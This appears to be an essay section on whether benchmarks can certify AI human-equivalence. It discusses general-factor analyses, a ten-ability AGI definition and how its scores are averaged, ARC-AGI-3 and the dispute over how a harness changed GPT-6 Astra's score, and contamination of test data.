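Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation. Developers at first mostly made the same kind of model bigger, but later they also built models that reasoned at length, wrote code particularly well or relied on tools. This is plausible, but seven models is a very small sample, and the "rise" in his title depends on an earlier group of only three. The correlations could also have fallen without any specialisation, because as models approach full marks on the older benchmarks, the differences between them shrink and chance makes up more of what is left. His statistical tests found one general factor in every group large enough to analyse, and never confirmed a second.

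Even a stable general factor in AI could have a different cause from the human one, most obviously the size of the model. In Hou and colleagues' study, the main component had a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of adjustable values in a model. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a dominant factor behind 19 leaderboard tasks, and size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns concludes that the factor is largely a proxy for size. When Kearns rescaled the scores and controlled for size, two large factors replaced the dominant one. But almost the same two factors appeared after rescaling alone, so the change of scale seems to have split the factor. The number of abilities researchers find in AI can therefore depend on the scale they choose.

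Developers can test the effect of size by training a larger model on more text, which raises most of its scores. Psychologists have no comparable way to raise a person's g, so the general factor in AI may be easier to explain than the one in people. There is also reason to doubt that the two factors are the same, since people who do well on IQ tests haven't read a thousand times as much as everyone else.

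Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* raises the possibility, similar to Thomson's, that a model's abilities are separate and developers improve all of them at once because customers want all of them. The benchmark scores would then look much the same as if a single underlying ability made the model good at many tasks. Epoch AI also found a smaller second component in the scores on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out, doing well at carrying out tasks on a computer but less well at vision and advanced mathematics. It treats this as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic had concentrated on some skills and the others hadn't kept pace.

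*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) adds that researchers who look for g in AI often assume that g explains human performance, which is still disputed. Pinker, who defends g as a measure of differences between people, considers it irrelevant to AI. He compares it to the overall score in a pentathlon. Good swimmers may also tend to fence and shoot well, but that doesn't explain how bodies work.

A general factor also describes how test-takers differ from one another, not how able any of them is. Suppose three AI models score 70, 80 and 90 on a mathematics test and 10, 20 and 30 on a test of planning a day's errands. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so the general factor is as strong as possible. If people average 50 on the first test and 95 on the second, every model beats them at mathematics but scores far below them at planning errands. So even when scores on two tasks correlate among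 models, a model that is better than people at one may not be better at the other.

In *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to place people and AI models on one scale. Most people get nearly everything right on certain abstract visual puzzles and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single scale could not capture both patterns, so the lab used four. By its estimates in August 2026, the best models had surpassed every human group on scientific knowledge, including committees of experts, though the lab thinks this reflects breadth of recall more than skill at doing science. On the abstract puzzles, the best models were probably ahead of the average person but still behind human experts, although the average person was still ahead in four of the lab's ten runs. The estimates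 are rough because the lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark.

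## Benchmarks as a substitute for full understanding

Scores on several abilities are harder to turn into a verdict than a single number, but testers could use them to certify human-equivalence without a theory of intelligence. Testers choose tasks that cover what people can do, measure how well people do them, and give the machine the same tasks. If the tasks cover enough human abilities, nobody needs to know how a brain does them. How well this reply to premise 3 works depends on who chooses the tasks, how they combine the scores, and whether success on these tasks is good evidence of success on others.

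### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper's co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, one of the field's best-known sceptics.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which psychologists developed by analysing how people's scores on many tests correlate. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that the model has three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard version lists 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones,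 such as smell and touch, and made ten categories from the rest, each worth 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
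| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The points for each ability are divided among narrower skills. Reasoning, for example, has four points for finding rules from examples, two for deduction, two for working out what other people believe, one for planning and one for adaptation. In one question about belief, a shopper picks up a can of crisps with mould inside, and the AI has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. GPT-5 got full marks on such questions but none for adaptation, which is tested with a card-sorting game where the player has to work out the rule from feedback.

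Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples but don't supply a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system using the best tests available at the time. This makes the benchmark harder to train for, though two careful graders could reach different totals. The scores in the table date from October 2025, so they cover GPT-5 but not the much stronger models released since.

The CHC model may also miss something, because this kind of analysis can find an ability only if people differ in it. If all adults were equally good at keeping track of who was in the room, their scores would be identical and couldn't correlate with anything, so the ability would never appear in the model. A machine might still lack it. Hendrycks and colleagues partly deal with this by including common sense, with questions such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Brain research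 might reveal whatever is still missing, as a defender of premise 3 could hope, but users who notice a machine making a strange mistake can also reveal it, and probably sooner.

### How the averaging rule changes the verdict

Adding up the points assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with no long-term memory would still get nine points for scoring 90% on speed. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would get the same 90% total as one that scored 90% on all ten. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system that scores 90% overall but cannot store memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total.

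The geometric mean treats the two systems very differently. It multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

G = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10).

The system that scores 90% on everything still gets 90% overall, but the one with a single zero gets zero, because anything multiplied by zero is zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, puts both rules into one family,

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p),

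where p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With two scores of 100 and 25, p = 1 gives the ordinary average of 62.5, p = −1 gives 40, and as p gets close to 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, 50. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%.

Those figures depend on how zeros are handled. To avoid multiplying by zero, Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using a billionth instead would give about 8%, even though nobody can measure the difference between those two scores for long-term memory.

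The case of Henry Molaison makes it hard to accept either averaging rule as the correct one. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of his brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could form almost no new lasting memories. Two years later he had an above-average IQ of 112. A geometric mean with a zero for memory would put his intelligence at zero, which is absurd. An ordinary average might put him near 90%, which wouldn't reflect that he needed care for the rest of his life. Someone who wants a machine to translate single documents can reasonably ignore its lack of lasting memory, but someone who wants it to manage a project for a year can't. The right weights depend on what the machine is for, and a complete theory of how memory works wouldn't supply them.

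### Google DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compares AI systems directly with people instead of adding up test scores. It rates separately how wide a range of tasks a system can do and how well it does them. "Emerging" systems are about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" systems perform at least as well as the median skilled adult, "Expert" ones reach the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" ones reach the 99th, and "Superhuman" ones outperform everybody. Skilled adults are those with the relevant skill, so a tester would compare a machine's English writing only with that of adults who are fluent and literate in English. The paper rates the 2023 version of ChatGPT as Emerging but general, and the chess program Stockfish as Superhuman but narrow.

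Separating the question of whether an AI is general from whether it is human-equivalent removes some confusion. In the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks the first large language models were already general, although they were barely articulate. If "AGI" means only generality, it arrived years ago, and it need not be human-equivalent in any respect.

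*Levels of AGI* leaves open which tasks to use. A later framework by Burnell and colleagues, also from Google DeepMind, narrows the choice to tasks that test ten faculties and compares the machine with a representative sample of adults on each faculty.

Matching the median on all ten faculties is a stricter standard than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would score above the median on every one. People's abilities tend to be correlated, and if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, the figure would be about one in eleven. A machine could therefore fall short of this standard and still be about as able, overall, as most of the people in the sample. A cautious certifier may want a standard this strict, but meeting it is not the same as matching an average person.

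### Chollet's measure of learning

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks tests of existing skills can mislead, because developers can give a system almost any skill with enough training. In 2019 he proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two people play chess equally well, but one needed 50 games to reach that level and the other needed 5,000, the faster learner is more intelligent by his measure.

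Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of benchmarks based on this idea. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the latest version, a set of small video games. Players see a grid of 64 by 64 squares and have at most seven kinds of action. They get no instructions and have to work out what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar objects and conventions such as green meaning "go", so that players would need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide.

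To score well, a system has to complete each level in few actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the machine takes a actions, its score for the level is

S = (h/a)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating people. If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, because anyone might complete the first by luck.

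ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains where the baseline comes from. The foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco, paying them about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 more for each game they solved. Each person had one attempt at a game they had never seen. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so those who didn't finish are left out. If ten people try a level and five complete it, in 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90 actions, the baseline is 40.

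The foundation also describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two people solved each game. Among the 25 public games, all ten people who tried one game solved it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. ARC Prize's results for the public games add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%, even though the foundation made these games easier than the private ones. A score of 100% therefore represents a hypothetical player who completes every level of every game about as quickly as the median finisher, and most people would score lower.

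The benchmark measures only part of what Chollet means by efficiency. It does not count thinking between moves or anything the system learned beforehand. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher whom Musser interviewed, objects that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet. A model that did so and a teenager who has read fifty books could get the same score, and the score would not show how each of them solved the games. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) similarly argues that comparisons of action counts can be good evidence of performance equivalence but do not establish organisational equivalence.

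### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5%. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. It also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software around a model that controls what information it retains and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's standard harness carried forward only the notes Astra saved. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserved Astra's reasoning between requests and compressed long histories to fit the model's input limit.

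Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "for me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Neither statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) by the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field. The ARC Prize foundation had warned that a perfect score on its benchmark would not prove AGI. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the foundation said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

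TNW also corrected a comparison that it and others had published between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

The 62.7% figure isn't necessarily the right one for comparing Astra with people, because the players in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. If they had lost every thought except what they wrote down, they would probably have done worse too. OpenAI had made a similar argument in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. The standard harness is useful for comparing companies'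 models under the same conditions, but the adapter seems closer to the conditions people played under.

A harness can also contain other people's solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* reports an experiment with harnesses that researchers had designed around a few of the public games. With one of these harnesses, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another, because the researchers had supplied a strategy that happened to suit the first game. OpenAI's adapter, by contrast, uses general features that any developer can use for any task. Still, the score is for the model and the adapter together, so anyone claiming human-equivalence from that score has to include the adapter in the description of the system.

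The AGI Society then compared Astra's results with the many tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. Besides the imitation game, these include the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and the Employment Test, in which a machine has to do jobs that people do for pay. Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten varied tasks and would treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Many of these tests had not been tried on Astra, and the society concluded that there was no generally accepted test for AGI. The proposals also cover different abilities, since the Coffee Test requires a body and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills.

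The society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had just announced a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it.

The difference between harnesses has persisted. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results that the foundation announced in December:

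| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the only perfect score, so even the answer to which model is best at these games depends on the test conditions.

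### Missing definitions and leaked answers

The three designs are unusually careful about what they measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences and found that many lacked this care. Only 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, 32.4% compared models with people, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate. The papers also date from 2024 or earlier.

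This seems to support premise 1, since a test without a clear criterion can't certify much, but nothing Bean and colleagues recommend requires knowledge of the brain. They want designers to define the ability, choose questions that represent it, and check that nothing else affects the score. Their example of a badly chosen sample is a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

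Contamination is harder to fix. It occurs when a system's training data included the test questions or very similar ones. Suppose a model can really solve 40 questions out of 100, and its training text contained the answers to half of the other 60. It would score 70 on this test but about 40 on 100 new questions of the same kind. Hendrycks and colleagues accuse some companies of inflating their scores in this way, and recommend rewording questions or replacing them with similar ones.

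Rewording doesn't help if developers have trained the model on the whole type of question. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how they could do this with the earlier grid puzzles. A model generates new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developers train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, any puzzle in the private test will closely resemble one the model has practised. The foundation believes something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model wrote about "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. The ARC puzzles use these colour codes, but the foundation's prompt mentioned neither the codes nor ARC.

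Other results suggest that narrow systems can do well on the grid puzzles. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million adjustable numbers, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 87.22% with an open-source model and no internet access. The entry combined many design and training choices aimed at the contest rather than relying on a single breakthrough. The tiny model's score also weakens one of Fourati's arguments. GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, close to Fourati's own figure of 24%, and he saw this as a sign that his measure was realistic. The same reasoning would imply that the tiny model is more general than GPT-5 was in 2025.

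### From separate scores to a general claim

Even perfect benchmarks would leave a gap between the scores and the claim that a machine is human-equivalent. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that people usually cross this gap in several steps and check the steps separately. A model does well on legal questions, so it can reason about law. A product built on the model should therefore do well at legal research. Lawyers will review its work, so few mistakes should reach clients. Reynolds's main principle is

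Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁),

which means that good evidence for each of two inferences is not automatically good evidence for the inference that joins them.

Suppose that a model makes a serious mistake in 10% of legal memos, and that a separate study finds that lawyers catch 80% of the serious mistakes in their junior colleagues' memos. If lawyers catch the model's mistakes at the same rate, 2% of its memos will reach clients with a serious mistake. But the model's mistakes may be more plausible than a junior lawyer's, and if lawyers catch only 20% of them, the figure is 8%. Both studies were sound, but the second covered only junior lawyers' mistakes. Reynolds cites a real case in which companies advertised legal research tools as free of invented material because of how they had built them, and researchers then found such material in more than 17% of answers.

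Reynolds traces the problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is either examined before some future date and green, or not examined before then and blue. All the emeralds examined so far are also grue, so the same evidence fits the prediction that those first examined after that date will be blue. Similarly, a high score on legal questions fits both "can reason about law" and "can answer legal questions when the relevant text is supplied". More questions of the same kind can't separate the two descriptions. A tester has to use a case where they lead to different predictions, such as a question that requires the model to find the relevant law itself.

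This is a serious objection to declaring a machine human-equivalent because it has reached the human level on ten separate tests. A person with ten adequate abilities can usually combine them, but testers have to check whether the machine can too, which they can do by testing the combination directly. Reynolds accepts that a firm can bypass the benchmark by studying a tool on the firm's own cases. Premise 3 faces a worse form of the same difficulty, since anyone who inferred human-level performance from a machine's resemblance to the brain would also need evidence for each step.

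The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel object to the idea of a single human level. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Strange Intelligence* (2026), they argue that AI is likely to combine superhuman abilities with failures few people would show, sometimes within one subject. They understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and they think nobody can reduce this to one number without making arbitrary choices. So neither a silly mistake nor a brilliant IQ score proves whether a system has general intelligence.

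Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was eight times Sol's under the same harness. Yet according to TNW, Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's broader index of tests, the same as the model it replaced, and did worse than that model on some kinds of work.

The choice of weights matters only when a machine is better than people at some things and worse at others. If it is at least as good at everything on the list, it comes out at least level under any sensible way of averaging. But suppose that a machine scores 95 on mathematics and 40 on planning, and that a typical person scores 60 on both. If mathematics has weight w and planning has weight 1 − w, the machine comes out ahead when

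95w + 40(1 − w) > 60,

which means when w is more than about 0.36. Someone who gives mathematics a third of the weight will put the person ahead, and someone who gives it half will put the machine ahead. There is no further fact about which of them is more intelligent overall. Anyone who wants to make a definite claim can still say that the machine is better at mathematics and worse at planning.

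### Fresh tasks and unseen work

Test designers can guard against contamination by using tasks that nobody has seen. To address doubts about what a score means, they can check whether scores predict how well a system does at other work.

ARC-AGI-3 relies heavily on fresh tasks. Of its 135 games, 110 are private, and the designers made these unlike the public ones. They rejected games that resembled existing video games or one another, and levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. Even the private games may not stay fresh, because the foundation has to send half of them to companies' servers to test their models, and it acknowledges a small risk of leaks. Unsolved research problems, as the Riemann hypothesis was until November, have no answer to leak, but they can't show whether a machine can do what an ordinary person can.

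The ADELE project tries to predict how AI models will perform on new questions. In 2025 Lexin Zhou and colleagues rated thousands of questions on 18 scales for how much they require abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, or knowledge of various fields. From which questions a model got right, they worked out the level it could manage on each scale. They could then compare this profile with a new question's ratings to predict whether the model would answer it correctly. For GPT-4o and LLaMa-3.1-405B, their predictions were right about 88% of the time.

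That figure needs a baseline, because if a model answers 80% of questions correctly, always predicting success is right 80% of the time. The questions also came from existing benchmarks, and predicting performance in a year-long job is much harder. But the method is the right kind of reply to Reynolds, because it tests the inference from old tasks to new ones instead of assuming it. Testers could also publish predictions about a machine's work in a hospital or a law firm before the work starts. If the profile predicted the results as well as similar profiles do for human employees, it would be hard to say what certification still lacked for that kind of work. If it didn't, the failed predictions would show where the list of abilities was incomplete.

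### Criteria that change after machines meet them

Critics of AI testing sometimes argue from its history that if testers drop each criterion as soon as a machine meets it, they may never have known what they were looking for. People treated chess as a mark of intelligence until a computer beat the world champion, and conversation until chatbots learned to converse. Musser describes how the field used to move the boundary between people and machines after each advance to keep the two apart, whereas the leading companies now want to erase it.

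In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. This was reasonable, because people who play chess brilliantly can also hold a conversation and learn other games. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by examining about 200 million positions per second, but it could do nothing else. Using chess as a test of general intelligence had depended on the assumption that skill at chess comes with these other abilities, and Deep Blue showed that the assumption was false.

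Full knowledge of the brain would not have prevented this mistake. A neuroscientist who understood exactly how Kasparov chose his moves would have known one way to play chess well, but not whether a machine could play well in a completely different way. Researchers had to study machines to find that out. The same is true of the tests that use conversation and coloured grids. In each case, researchers learned something about the test that they could not have learned by studying people alone, much as experimenters learned which thermometers to distrust by using them.

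This defence can also excuse bad faith, since anyone who dislikes a result can claim to have learned that the test was flawed. A change of criterion is easier to trust if its supporters can point to something that people who pass the old test can do and the machine can't. It also helps if they announce the new criterion before they know how machines will do on it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says that because Hendrycks and colleagues' list of ten abilities comes from an established theory, nobody can narrow it after seeing a system's results without openly revising it. But the theory did not specify how to adapt the tests for machines or weight the scores, so those choices can still be adjusted.

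Any new criterion for human-equivalence should apply to people too. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark and only does things he could do, but faster. Goertzel is an accomplished researcher, and most people couldn't do everything he can. If a machine needs an unusual creative spark to count as human-equivalent, people should have to meet the same requirement.

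ARC Prize describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target and designs a new benchmark whenever the old one becomes too easy. Chollet has suggested an end point, writing in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. A machine could therefore satisfy the method in principle, despite the changing benchmarks. Chollet's criterion is usable even though nobody can list the tasks in advance, and it doesn't refer to the brain.

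By that standard the gap has been closing quickly. AI systems took about five years to begin doing well on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and four contest teams had passed 85% by December 2026. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 less than six months after the test's release. There may be few tasks of this kind left to find, or developers may have become better at preparing for whatever the foundation publishes, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and wants it to test whether systems can invent new ideas. If most people fail it too, it will no longer measure a gap between AI and ordinary people.
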